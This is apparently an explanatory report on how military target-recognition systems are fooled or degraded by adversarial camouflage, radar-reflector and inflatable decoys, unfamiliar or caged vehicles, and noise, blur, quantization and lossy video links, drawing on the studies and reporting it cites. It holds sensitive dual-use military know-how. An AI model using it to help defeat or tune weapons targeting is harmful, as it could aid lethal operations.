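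Making an optimised pattern means searching for whatever lowers a particular model's score the most, which requires access to that model or one that behaves similarly. The Berlin designer Simon Weckert has made a civilian example, a shirt that stops a surveillance system from recognising its wearer as a person. Губайловский, in *Дизайнер создал футболку с цифровым камуфляжем*, reports that a neural network produced the pattern by competing against the detector it had to fool. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, reports seeing the shirt in action.

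Such a pattern can do more damage than an arbitrary one, but it may lose much of its effect on a different model or after retraining. It also has to work despite mud, shadows and changes of angle that its designer cannot fully control. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russia has captured and dismantled a Hornet, but without the software that makes it work. Unless Russia has obtained the software since, it could optimise a pattern only against a substitute model, and that pattern might not fool the Hornet.

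## Decoys and unfamiliar equipment

A decoy causes a false alarm in a drone's software by copying the features that the software has learned. Stripes on a real truck can at most cause the opposite error, a missed target. New and rebuilt vehicles are more like the striped trucks, since they are targets without the expected features. If a developer lowers the alarm threshold to catch strange-looking vehicles, the software will also mistake more decoys for targets.

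### Decoy drones and radar reflectors

Russia sends cheap decoy drones into Ukraine alongside its Shahed attack drones. The two main types are the Gerbera, made of plywood and foam, and the Parodiya, a small plane with stubby wings that reportedly reached the field in early 2024, according to Kyiv Post. Hodunova (2024) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence thinks Russia uses such drones to overload air defences. They can make up half of a mass launch, though Ukrainian News adds that they are much less effective than Moscow could have hoped. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) puts their price below $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

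Foam and plywood let most radar waves through, so these drones would return only a weak echo on their own. Both therefore carry a Luneburg lens. In its ideal form this is a ball that bends incoming radar waves to a point on its far side, where a metal surface sends them back the way they came. The strength of an echo is usually given as an area, the radar cross-section σ. For an ideal lens of radius r and a radar of wavelength λ,

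σ = 4π³r⁴ / λ²

An ideal lens with a radius of 10 cm has a radar cross-section of about 14 square metres at a wavelength of 3 cm, and doubling the radius makes the echo 16 times as strong. Kyiv Post describes the Parodiya's reflector as a 3D-printed metallic sphere with many faces, which is probably cruder than an ideal lens. According to UNITED24 Media, it can still imitate a Shahed-136 on radar.

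Both sides also have simpler designs. Sutton's *Ukraine Decoy UAV* describes a Russian drone with foil-covered wings and a Ukrainian one that is little more than a plastic pipe with wings and a reflector inside. Russia also hung reflectors from balloons in early 2023, apparently without much success. UNITED24 Media reported from an arms fair in June 2026 that a newer Ukrainian decoy, the Spectr, has an adjustable reflector.

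A reflector makes a decoy look like a Shahed on radar but not on camera. The Shahed has a triangular wing, so a camera on an interceptor drone could in principle distinguish it from a Parodiya decoy at close range, but only after the defender has launched the interceptor.

A drone recognised as a decoy type may still be dangerous. The Gerbera can also carry a warhead or look for air-defence positions, according to Perepechko's *Russian fake drones “Gerbers” have foreign parts*. ABC News' *Operation False Target* describes a Russian plan to mix a deadly new weapon among the decoys. If air-defence software has learned to give Gerberas a low priority and Russia then arms one in ten, the same radar echo will sometimes warrant a high priority, which is a concept shift. Training on more pictures of Gerberas would not help if the armed ones look identical to the unarmed ones.

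### Painted and inflatable decoys

In September 2023, a satellite photographed the outline of a Tu-95 bomber, with a black cockpit, painted on the tarmac of Russia's Engels air base (image in The War Zone's *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base’s Apron*). Painted fighters appeared at several other bases around the same time. According to The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024), the paintings are meant to deceive Ukrainian drones that use basic cameras to recognise the shapes of aircraft.

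Aircraft painted on the ground fool only a camera that looks almost straight down. From an angle they look flat, and radar detects smooth tarmac. Business Insider noticed that the painted fighters cast no shadows, unlike the real aircraft beside them. With the sun 30° above the horizon, a tail fin 5 metres high casts a shadow almost 9 metres long, easily visible in a sharp satellite image. A model can learn to use shadows as a cue if its training images include painted aircraft. Otherwise, it may recognise aircraft by outline alone.

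The Aviationist also reports a British intelligence finding that Russian helicopters regularly landed on the painted fighters. An analyst who sees a helicopter parked on top of a fighter knows that the fighter is fake. A detector that processes one image at a time cannot use this evidence when the image was taken without a helicopter there.

Inflatable vehicles have height and cast shadows, so they can fool a camera from more angles. Finabel (2025), an organisation of European armies, traces decoys back to the wooden guns of the American Civil War and the inflatable tanks of 1944. Sandboxx describes a Russian regiment that owns inflatable copies of tanks, fighter aircraft and entire S-300 missile batteries, some with heat packs to fool thermal cameras. In a US Army exercise, soldiers set up inflatables next to transmitters that sent false radio signals to draw artillery fire (The War Zone's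 *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery*).

| Decoy | Sensor it can fool | Sensor that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Parodiya | Air-defence radar | Camera at close range |
| Painted aircraft | Camera looking straight down | Camera at a slant, radar |
| Plain inflatable | Camera | Thermal camera, often radar |
| Inflatable with heat packs | Camera and thermal camera | Often radar, unless it also has a reflector |

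### How decoys change the meaning of an alarm

Suppose a detector flags 90% of real vehicles and 70% of decoys. In an area with R real vehicles and D decoys, ignoring all other false alarms, the share of its alarms that are right is

0.9R / (0.9R + 0.7D)

If there are 100 real vehicles and 100 decoys, the detector raises 90 alarms over vehicles and 70 over decoys, so 56% of alarms are right. Picking an object at random would give a 50% chance of finding a real vehicle, so the alarms do very little to separate vehicles from decoys. With three decoys for every vehicle, only 30% of alarms are right.

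The detector still finds 90% of the real vehicles, so its recall has not changed. A developer who tests it on images without decoys would see no problem.

An army that fires at every alarm in the first case uses 160 munitions to attack 90 real vehicles, or 1.8 per vehicle. Maurin argues that armies should judge decoys partly by whether the enemy spends more on attacking a decoy than its owner spent on making it.

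A second sensor can reduce false alarms. Suppose a thermal detector flags 90% of real vehicles and 30% of decoys, and the system raises an alarm only when both detectors flag the same object. If their errors are independent, the system flags 81% of real vehicles and 21% of decoys, and 79% of its alarms are right, but it misses 19% of real vehicles instead of 10%. If heat packs raise the thermal detector's rate on decoys to 70%, only 62% of alarms are right, and the system still misses 19% of real vehicles.

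### The missing test of vision models on decoys

The 70% in this example is invented because there seems to be no published measurement of how often a vision model mistakes a physical decoy for a real vehicle. Maurin would have good reason to cite one, since he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, after serving in a command post at Pokrovsk. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call from the command post, pretending to be in a trench at Kotlyne, and two minutes later a drone filmed Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check the trench. This was a human reaction, and Maurin writes that the effect of deception on automated classifiers "is my proposal, not an observed result".

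Maurin expects a new decoy to be most likely to work the first time a system encounters it. After that, developers can train the system on confirmed examples, as they can with new paint on trucks. Even a decoy that the software rejects may take up an analyst's time or the system's computing capacity, but he calls this a hypothesis too. Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI* similarly predicts that crude decoys will lose value as AI learns their flaws, while decoys designed around the features that AI uses may gain value. Saab sells camouflage and offers no measurements for this prediction either.

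MSTAR, the standard set of radar images of military vehicles, includes a decoy object that researchers could use for a similar test. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, found that the vast majority of papers leave it out, so their accuracy figures include no cases where the right answer was "not a target". Because the object is an arrangement of simple metal shapes and looks little like a tank, even a good score on it would be weak evidence of good performance on inflatables.

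Battlefield footage shows that such mistakes can happen, but not how often. In a video from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris (Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025)). The software may have mistaken the debris for the vehicle, or it may have lost track of the vehicle.

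Wrecks are accidental decoys, and whether one counts as a target depends on the user. In 2025 the US Army's 4th Infantry Division spent a week training its models to label old vehicles on a firing range as tanks, so that the label would trigger a practice fire mission (ExecutiveGov, quoting the division's commander). The label is correct on the range, where soldiers shoot at those hulks, but in a war it would trigger fire on tanks that are already destroyed. The developers would need to reverse it before deployment.

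### Why a new vehicle gets an old name

A standard classifier produces a score z for each class on its list and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the classes, so the probabilities always add up to one. If the classes are tank, truck and armoured carrier, and an image gets scores of 2, 0 and 0, the classifier outputs "tank" with 79% confidence. An unfamiliar machine that matches all three classes badly, with scores of −8, −10 and −10, gets the same result, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The output therefore doesn't show that none of the classes fitted well.

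Many detectors score each class separately and draw no box if every score is low. A new vehicle can then also go unmarked, so the operator gets either a familiar name or nothing. (Speech recognisers have a similar problem with the names of new weapons.)

A classifier can be designed to answer "unknown" when its confidence is low, but this works worst on objects that resemble a known class. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) gives the example of an unfamiliar aircraft that looks like a C-47 transport. In its tests on bird species, a classifier with a confidence check wrongly accepted 16% of unknown birds as known ones. Among the unknown birds for which it was at least 90% confident, it wrongly accepted 44%. In one comparison, better image features raised accuracy on known classes from 10% to 50%, but also raised the rate of confident false acceptance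 from 48% to 87%.

A stricter check rejects familiar objects too. *Open Horizons* (2025) set the threshold so that three networks rejected 95% of unknown objects. With the simplest check, which uses the network's confidence in its top answer, two ordinary image networks also rejected 85% and 87% of known objects, which would make them useless to an operator. CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, rejected 40%. The best of the other three checks lowered these figures only slightly.

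Most new military vehicles look like their predecessors, so they are among the hard cases. As with camouflaged tanks, misidentification matters most when the model confuses an enemy vehicle with a friendly or civilian one.

### Tanks under cages and sheds

The war in Ukraine has also produced vehicles that look unlike any before them. Crews on both sides weld cages of bars and mesh over turrets to stop small drones. From 2024, some Russian crews built sheet-metal sheds over their tanks, which soldiers nicknamed turtle tanks. Others have since covered the metal with rods or frayed steel cable.

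A cage leaves much of the hull and tracks visible, so it is a covariate shift much like a net. A shed hides the turret, the hull and often most of the tracks. It also gives the tank the outline of a small barn, whereas foliage only breaks the outline up. Sheds may therefore cause a larger loss than the 34% that Stein and colleagues measured for camouflage, but nobody appears to have published a score for either cages or sheds.

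Retraining should recover part of the loss, because the barrel sticking out of the front, the lower edge of a track and the ruts behind it still show that there is a tank inside. But if the shed covers everything that distinguishes a T-62 from a T-72, no amount of training will let a model tell them apart in a photograph.

A detector that has learned to recognise these sheds may also flag real sheds. Movement would help distinguish them, since real sheds are stationary, but a model that treats each frame separately cannot detect it. These sheds also vary more than factory-built vehicles because each crew builds its own, and photographs of eight of them show eight different designs.

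### Civilian detectors on Soviet armour

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) examines how badly detectors do when they have never trained on military vehicles. It tests eight families of detectors on 80 new videos from a European defence project. The videos show people, cars, vans and military vehicles, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles and self-propelled howitzers. The footage is not public, so none of the detectors can have trained on it.

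The researchers merged everything from bicycles to trains into a single class, "vehicle", so a detector that called a tank a truck still counted as right. Even so, the best detector, RT-DETR, only approached an average precision of 30 on both aerial and ground-level images. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning on drone footage of Chinese cities improved scores on the aerial images but lowered them on the ground-level ones.

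Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. The low scores make that plausible, but the experiment did not include a detector trained on such images, so it does not show how much the training would raise them. The scores are also averages that include people and civilian cars, and some targets were small or partly hidden by trees, so a detector might have missed a tank for reasons other than an unfamiliar hull. The comparison between aerial and ground views is uncertain too, because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, where there was snow.

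### Unseen vehicles in radar images

Radar researchers have tested for years whether classifiers can reject unknown vehicles, mostly on MSTAR. *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) follows a common design. It trains a network on the BMP-2, the BTR-70 armoured carrier and the T-72, then tests it on 588 images of those three and 548 images of two "confusers", the 2S1 howitzer and the ZIL-131 truck. An image is classed as a confuser if none of the network's three probabilities reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the share of known vehicles correctly identified as targets and the share of confusers wrongly accepted.

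High scores on this test can mislead because the ground in MSTAR differs from vehicle to vehicle. Shaya showed that a network can identify most of the vehicles from an image of the ground alone. A network may therefore reject the ZIL-131 because it does not recognise the field the truck was standing in. On a battlefield, known and unknown vehicles may share a field, and known vehicles keep moving to new ones. The same network could then accept the ZIL-131 on familiar ground while rejecting a T-72 on unfamiliar ground.

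Some tests support this worry. Shaya cites work by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy fell to 50–60% after they swapped the ground in the test images. Cropping the images to the vehicle reduces the problem, but the 2020 survey notes that researchers crop to different sizes, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* evened out the strength of the ground's echo relative to the vehicle's, which reduced the ground's influence, but networks with many parameters still overfitted to it.

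Two confusers are also a small sample, and a truck is not much like any of the three armoured vehicles. Similar vehicles are harder to tell apart. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) trained networks on simulated radar images of the MSTAR vehicles and tested them on real ones. The networks classified the D7 bulldozer correctly 99% of the time but the T-72 only 76%, and labelled 20% of the T-72 images as T-62s. Overall accuracy was about 88%, and counting the two tanks as one class raised it to 92%, so confusion between them caused about a third of all errors. These networks were trained on both tanks, and one trained only on the T-62 would presumably mislabel even more of the T-72s as T-62s.

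That 88% may be better evidence of vehicle recognition than the usual 99%, because networks trained on simulated images have less opportunity to learn to link each vehicle to the real field where it was recorded. The result also suggests that simulated images could help prepare a network for a vehicle nobody has yet recorded with radar, as long as someone can build a 3D model of it.

MSTAR also contains several individual T-72s and BMP-2s, so researchers can train on one vehicle and test on another of the same type. The T-72s differ in details such as fuel drums and side skirts. This is a useful test of small changes, but the data dates from the 1990s and includes no vehicle with anything like a shed welded onto it.

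In Shaya's tests, ten of 40 civilian vehicle types had no training images at the test angle, and recognition of those ten suffered more as the change in viewing angle grew. When their nearest training images were 15° away, the network recognized 68.6% of them, slightly below the 71.0% reached when no type had training images at the test angle. At 30°, the corresponding figures were 28.7% and 41.0%, and the network mislabeled 69% of the ten types' images as one of the other 30 types. Shaya thinks the network learns to treat the look of an angle as a sign that the vehicle is one of the types it has seen at that angle.

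### How many photographs a new class needs

An army that spots a new vehicle may have only a handful of photographs of it. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, all at TNO, trained the detector RF-DETR to tell apart 15 types of military vehicle, using either 8 or 24 photographs of each. They then tried to make up for the shortage of photographs by adding artificial images.

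They fine-tuned a separate copy of the image generator FLUX for each vehicle type, using the same 8 or 24 photographs. One language model described the photographs, another wrote new descriptions in the same style, and FLUX turned these into 150 images per type. As in the camouflage experiment, GroundingDINO drew the boxes and nobody had to label the types.

FLUX tended to show vehicles from the front or slightly to the side, whatever the description asked for. So in a second version, the researchers rendered a 3D model of the vehicle from many angles, extracted the edges and had FLUX generate images from them. They also tried adding the plain 3D renderings to the training set. The table gives the mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on 449 real photographs, averaged over three runs.

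| Training images | 8 photographs per type | 24 photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| With FLUX images | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| With edge-guided FLUX images | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| With 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| With edge-guided FLUX images and 3D renderings | 82.7 | 89.3 |

A detector trained on eight photographs plus both kinds of artificial image did almost as well as one trained on 24 photographs alone. But most of the gain from artificial images requires a 3D model, which an army may not have for a vehicle it has just seen. Without one, FLUX images added 8.0 points, or 40% of what the 16 extra photographs added. Artificial images could not replace photographs entirely. The detector scored 48.8 when trained only on FLUX images, even though FLUX had itself been trained on eight photographs, and 26.6 when trained only on 3D renderings. With 24 photographs, the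 artificial images added at most 6.2 points.

The figure of eight understates the number of photographs needed for each type, because the researchers used another ten to decide which version of the detector to keep, making 18 in total. RF-DETR and FLUX had also trained on very large general image collections, which probably included some Leopards and Abrams but could not include a vehicle that first appeared last week.

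As in the camouflage experiment, the photographs were mostly close-ups. Fokkinga and colleagues conclude that the extra images mainly helped the detector classify vehicles rather than find them, so the scores are a poor guide to its results on images from a high-flying drone.

The experiment also used equally small training sets for all 15 types. In practice, developers would add one new vehicle to a detector already trained on thousands of images of many others. The first pictures of a new tank often come from a parade or an arms fair, while those of older tanks come from the front. A detector trained on that mixture could learn to classify any muddy tank in a treeline as an older type, much as Shaya's network did with viewing angles. Pasting the new tank into front-line scenes, or having FLUX draw it there, should weaken that association, but the TNO tests did not measure this.

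## Noisy, blurred and compressed video on detectors of five sizes

A detector can miss a vehicle it normally recognizes if the picture is bad. Drone cameras produce grainy images at dusk and blurred ones in fast turns, and the radio link to the ground can degrade the video further. In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) measured how much several kinds of image damage reduced the performance of one detector in five sizes. They added the damage by computer to everyday photographs, so the results are better for comparing sizes than for predicting losses on a real drone.

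### How a drone's picture gets damaged

A camera sensor counts the photons, or particles of light, that reach each pixel during an exposure. The count varies at random by about the square root of its average. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1%, which is too little to notice. At dusk the same pixel may collect only 100 photons and vary by about 10, or 10%. The camera then brightens the image, which amplifies this variation and makes the picture look grainy.

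In poor light, a longer exposure reduces noise but adds blur, because the drone moves while the camera collects light. At 20 metres per second, the drone travels 20 cm in a hundredth of a second. If each pixel covers 5 cm of ground, that movement smears every point across 4 pixels.

Raw colour video at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 gigabits per second, far more than most drone radios can send. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and stores the fine detail in each block coarsely or not at all. Video formats such as H.264 save more by storing a complete picture, called a keyframe, only now and then, and just the changes in between. If a data packet with part of a keyframe goes missing, the receiver applies the later changes to a faulty picture, and smears and blocky patches move around with the scene (Chang and Fu, 2022, *Lost in Transmission*).

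Many small FPV drones, which pilots fly using a live camera view, still send analogue video because it is cheap, light and fast. Interference adds horizontal bands, flicker and false colours to the picture, but it can't cause packet loss because an analogue signal has no packets.

| Damage | Where it arises | Does it reach a model on the drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Camera | Yes |
| Motion blur | Camera | Yes |
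| Compression | Video encoder | Not if the model reads the camera directly |
| Lost packets | Digital radio link | No |
| Interference | Analogue radio link | No |

Noise and blur affect onboard models such as the Hornet's guidance, but a jammed video link does not. A model on a ground station receives video degraded by both the camera and the link.

### Noise and blur on YOLO12

Karimov and colleagues tested the nano, small, medium, large and extra-large versions of YOLO12 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. To imitate sensor noise, they added Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel's brightness by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. On a scale of 0 to 255, the typical change was 10 to 30 levels for low noise and 35 to 55 for medium noise. For medium blur, they blended each pixel with its neighbours in a square 7 to 11 pixels wide.

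The scores below are mAP over the ten stricter IoU thresholds, at 32-bit precision. The scores in noise are calculated from the clean scores and the relative drops.

| Size | Clean mAP | mAP in medium noise | Drop in medium noise | Drop in low noise | Drop in medium blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40.5 | 16.5 | 59.3% | 24.5% | 13.1% |
| Small | 47.6 | 25.2 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 12.4% |
| Medium | 52.3 | 35.7 | 31.6% | 13.3% | 12.3% |
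| Large | 53.5 | 37.6 | 29.7% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Extra-large | 55.1 | 40.1 | 27.2% | 11.1% | 11.9% |

The extra-large detector did about as well in medium noise as the nano detector did on clean pictures. Its lead over the nano detector was 14.7 points on clean pictures and 23.7 in medium noise. Of that 23.7-point lead, 19.3 points came from going from the nano to the medium-sized model, and only 4.4 from going on to the extra-large one. On the researchers' desktop graphics card, the medium-sized model took 20.5 milliseconds per image and the extra-large one took 61.3.

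Blur lowered the scores of detectors of every size by a similar proportion. This may be because blur removes fine detail that no model can recover, whereas noise leaves more of the detail and adds false texture that larger models are better at filtering out. The researchers did not retrain the detectors on noisy or blurred pictures, so the experiment can't confirm this explanation.

Low contrast, light blur and JPEG compression at quality settings of 20 to 45 out of 100 generally lowered scores by less than 2%. The researchers built a mixed test set in which half the images had one random kind of damage. On that set, the nano model lost 7.8% and the extra-large one 4.2%. A buyer could not tell from those two figures that the nano model loses more than half its score in medium noise.

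### The cost of 8-bit numbers

Quantization to 8 bits lowered the score at every size, even on clean images:

| Size | Clean, 32-bit | Clean, 8-bit | Medium noise, 32-bit | Medium noise, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40.5 | 33.3 | 16.5 | 13.1 |
| Small | 47.6 | 41.1 | 25.2 | 21.5 |
| Medium | 52.3 | 48.5 | 35.7 | 31.0 |
| Large | 53.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 | 35.6 |
| Extra-large | 55.1 | 52.0 | 40.1 | 34.0 |

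At 8 bits, the nano model scored 7.2 points lower on clean images than at 32 bits, a loss of 18%, while the large one scored 2.7 points lower, a loss of 5%. The 8-bit models were also more sensitive to noise. Their relative drops were 1.4 to 6.4 percentage points larger than at 32 bits in low noise, and 0.3 to 7.5 points larger in medium noise. Under medium blur, the lower precision made little consistent difference. The small and medium models lost slightly less than at 32 bits, the nano and large ones about the same, and the extra-large one more (15.1% instead of 11.9%).

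Noise hurt the nano model far more than quantization did. Noise alone lowered its score from 40.5 to 16.5, and 8-bit quantization lowered it by another 3.4 points.

Using 16-bit numbers barely reduced accuracy. On this graphics card, 16-bit models also ran faster than 8-bit ones at every size. The nano model, for example, took 2.2 milliseconds at 16 bits and 2.6 at 8 bits. A developer with that card would gain no speed by accepting the accuracy loss from 8 bits. However, 8-bit weights take half as much memory, and some small AI chips run only 8-bit models.

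Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, found something similar on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and drones. They tested 26 models that count people in crowds, and the 8-bit versions were slower than the 16-bit ones in 17 of 104 measurements. The 8-bit versions were more sensitive to image damage than the 32-bit ones in 44 of the 104 cases and less sensitive in 60, a split that chance could explain. These figures average over 23 kinds of damage, so they don't rule out YOLO12's extra sensitivity to noise. Gaussian noise was one of the two kinds of damage for which quantization to 8 bits changed the results most, for better or worse.

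Quantizing a model to 4-bit numbers can reduce its accuracy more on noisy images than on clean ones. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) quantized a small image classifier called DeiT-s. Its accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.9% on clean images, but from 33.2% to 28.9% in the heaviest Gaussian noise. Another classifier, ResNet50, lost only 0.15 points in a different kind of heavy noise. But its file shrank only from 98 to 91 megabytes, while that of DeiT-s shrank from 84 to 26. Most of ResNet50 apparently stayed at full precision, so its result is poor evidence that it tolerates 4-bit numbers.

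### Calibrating on damaged images

A model's weights are fixed, so a developer can see their range before quantizing them, but its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, change with every image. Karimov and colleagues used static quantization, which fixes the activation range in advance. To set that range, the developer runs sample images through the model and chooses a limit T for each layer from the activations that appear, a process called calibration. With 8 bits, the step size is T / 127, and the model cuts any activation larger than T to T.

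Suppose T is 6.35, which gives a step of 0.05. If noise produces an activation of 9, the model uses 6.35 instead. Doubling T to 12.7 would preserve the 9 but also double the step to 0.10, so the model would round every ordinary activation more coarsely.

Developers normally calibrate on clean images, so noisy ones may produce activations beyond the limits set during calibration. The researchers therefore compared calibration on 1,000 clean images with calibration on an equal mix of clean and damaged ones. For most model sizes and kinds of damage, the results were almost identical. The small, medium and large models each had the same mAP on clean images to four decimal places under both calibrations, which suggests the software chose nearly the same limits either way.

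Calibration could also have recovered little of the loss. The nano model lost 59.3% of its score in medium noise at 32 bits and 60.6% at 8 bits, so rounding and clipping account for very little of it. Calibration does not change the weights, so a better choice of T does not enable a model to recognise a noisy truck that it cannot recognise at full precision.

Karimov and colleagues single out the extra-large model as an exception because calibrating on the mixed set reduced its drop in medium noise from 34.7% to 28.1%. But this calibration also lowered the clean score from 52.0 to 50.3, which makes any relative drop look smaller. The model's absolute score rose by 2.2 points in medium noise and did not improve in low noise or medium blur. Mixed calibration also reduced the large model's drop in low noise from 18.4% to 12.9% but increased the medium model's from 17.2% to 22.0%. These inconsistent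 changes may be due more to differences between individual calibration runs than to the method.

### Resizing a noisy picture

Detectors shrink each picture to a fixed size before processing it, and how they shrink it can matter more than the choice of model. In *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler (2026) trained five YOLO versions, from YOLOv5 to YOLO11, to find 23 kinds of workshop tool on a plain background. They then added noise that turned random pixels black or white.

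YOLO normally resizes images with bilinear interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from only the nearest few original ones. Area interpolation averages all the original pixels that the new one covers. When an image shrinks from 1920 to 640 pixels across, each new pixel covers nine original ones. Averaging nine independent errors cuts the typical error to a third, because the error falls with the square root of the number of pixels averaged.

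In strong noise, YOLOv8 scored 29.4 with bilinear interpolation and 78.3 with area interpolation, compared with 81.2 on clean images. The other versions gained 48 to 53 points from the same change. For a drone with a high-resolution camera, area interpolation is a simple fix that doesn't require a larger model. It works best for large targets, because a distant truck 12 pixels long shrinks to 4 pixels with either method.

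Shrinking images by averaging pixels could do little to reduce noise in the YOLO12 experiment, because COCO photographs are already close to the size that YOLO usually processes. The losses it measured from noise may therefore be too high for a high-resolution camera whose images the software shrinks this way.

Niżeniec and colleagues also tested models on COCO, where they added the noise after resizing. Noise and strong blur then did the most harm, and larger models lost fewer points than smaller ones. This supports the trend seen in YOLO12, using a different kind of noise and five other versions of the detector. On the images of workshop tools, the smallest models were again the least robust, although the best and worst models differed by only 2.3 points on clean images, compared with 21 on COCO.

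These researchers had only 439 training photographs of the tools, so they used augmentation (noise, blur, rotation and changes of colour and brightness) to expand the set to 12,292. This raised scores on clean images by 18 to 23 points. They did not report scores on noisy images for models trained without augmentation, so the study does not show how much augmentation reduced the drop in scores caused by noise.

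### Everyday photographs and drone images

COCO shows people, furniture and vehicles mostly from the ground and at close range. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that the standard detector Cascade R-CNN scored about 50% lower on VisDrone, a collection of drone images, than on ground-level collections. Like a camouflaged object, a small vehicle seen from above can lose less detail before a detector misses it.

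This is clearest for compression. In *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are*, Qi, Ding and colleagues (2026) compressed VisDrone images to about 0.2 bits per pixel, less than a hundredth of their raw size. For objects smaller than 16 × 16 pixels, which make up 36% of the objects in those images, a medium-sized YOLOv8 detector's score fell from 8.7 to 4.6, a relative drop of 47%. The loss on COCO was under 2%, but the compression there was lighter and the objects were larger. The detector had trained on drone images, so an unfamiliar view from above does not explain the drop.

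Karimov and colleagues also did not test the settings at which JPEG compression does the most harm. Poyser and Atapour-Abarghouei (2020), in *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression*, found that performance on five vision tasks fell significantly when JPEG quality was below 15. For H.264 video, it fell significantly at settings above 40, where higher numbers mean stronger compression. Retraining on compressed images recovered much of the lost performance in some cases, so part of the loss occurred because the models had not been trained on such images.

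A drone can save data by sending only the parts of an image where its own detector finds something, but tiny objects often get low confidence scores. With the usual threshold of 0.25, the drone never sent the regions containing 41.5% of the tiny objects in VisDrone. Qi and colleagues instead weigh the chance that a region contains real objects against the bytes needed to send it. Their method needed 42.4% less data than a well-tuned threshold for the same accuracy on tiny objects, but 25.4% more for the same accuracy on objects of all sizes, because it drops large regions first at low data rates.

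The artificial noise and blur are also simpler than the real kinds. Gaussian noise is equally strong in bright and dark areas, while photon noise varies with brightness, and many cameras smooth the noise into blotches. The blur in the YOLO12 test spreads in all directions, like poor focus, whereas a moving camera smears the scene in the direction of movement. A picture taken at dusk may be dark, noisy, blurred and compressed at once. Hasan and Peng note that their benchmark, like the YOLO12 test, does not cover such combinations. Their ranking of separate kinds of damage broadly agrees with the YOLO12 results. In their benchmark, sensor and exposure problems raised counting errors by 63% on average, optical and motion problems by 58%, and encoding and transmission problems by 32%.

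### Video over weak radio links

*Semantics First, Pixels Later* (Xu, 2026) tested the same detector and tracking software on a drone's original video and on H.265-compressed video. The task was to notice events, mostly several people converging on one spot.

| Video that the software analysed | Share of events found |
|---|---|
| Original, on the drone | 67% |
| Sent at about 1 megabit per second | 68% |
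| Sent at about 100 kilobits per second | 58% |
| Sent at about 64 kilobits per second | 42% |
| Sent at 11 to 33 kilobits per second | 26% or less |

Running the software on the drone did not improve accuracy when the link carried 1 megabit per second. At 64 kilobits it improved accuracy a lot, but only if the drone's computer could keep up with the video. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small onboard computer, the software processed about 4.5 frames a second. When Xu simulated processing only every seventh frame, the version that makes its decisions live found 28% of events, down from 69%. A slow computer can therefore reduce detection about as much as a very weak link. Nearly all the video came from one sports ground, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

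Xu's comparison does not include packet loss, which can damage video even when it is rare. If a keyframe takes 100 packets and each has a 0.1% chance of being lost, about 10% of keyframes arrive incomplete. At a loss rate of 1%, 63% do. When Chang and Fu sent videos through an emulated network with settings measured on real links, the object-tracking score fell once packet loss exceeded 0.1%. On a link modelled on Wi-Fi in Nepal, which lost 4.8% of packets and was also slow, the accuracy of an action-recognition model fell from 69.4% to 23.4%.

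Augmentation recovered at most about 3 points of the accuracy lost to heavy visual damage. The reported losses are probably too low, because the researchers left out videos that had become unreadable. A detector that treats each frame separately may recover faster than these models, since it can start again at the next intact keyframe.

There is little evidence from real links. In *Autonomous UAV Navigation for Search and Rescue Missions* (2025), a drone sent video over Wi-Fi to a computer running a YOLO detector. Occasional faulty frames could make the system lose the person it was following, but the paper doesn't report how often. *A real-time UAS hyperspectral anomaly detection system* (2026) reports that pixels lost during real drone flights reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers gave each missing pixel a score of zero, so its loss did not spread to later frames the way damage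 to an H.264 keyframe does.

A link can also deliver a clear picture too late. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) describes a drive in which the network's speed dropped within milliseconds, but the video software took about 10 seconds to reduce its data rate. During that time, the delay per frame rose to as much as 0.22 seconds. A truck moving at 15 metres per second covers 3.3 metres in 0.22 seconds, so even a box drawn perfectly on the delayed frame would be 3.3 metres behind the truck.

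### Recorded interference from an FPV drone

In *AnalogDepth*, Amorim and Proença (2026) recorded the interference on a real analogue link. They clamped a small FPV drone in front of a blank surface and subtracted the typical picture from each frame, leaving only the noise. The noise was largely broad bands and changes in overall brightness, unlike the independent specks of Gaussian noise.

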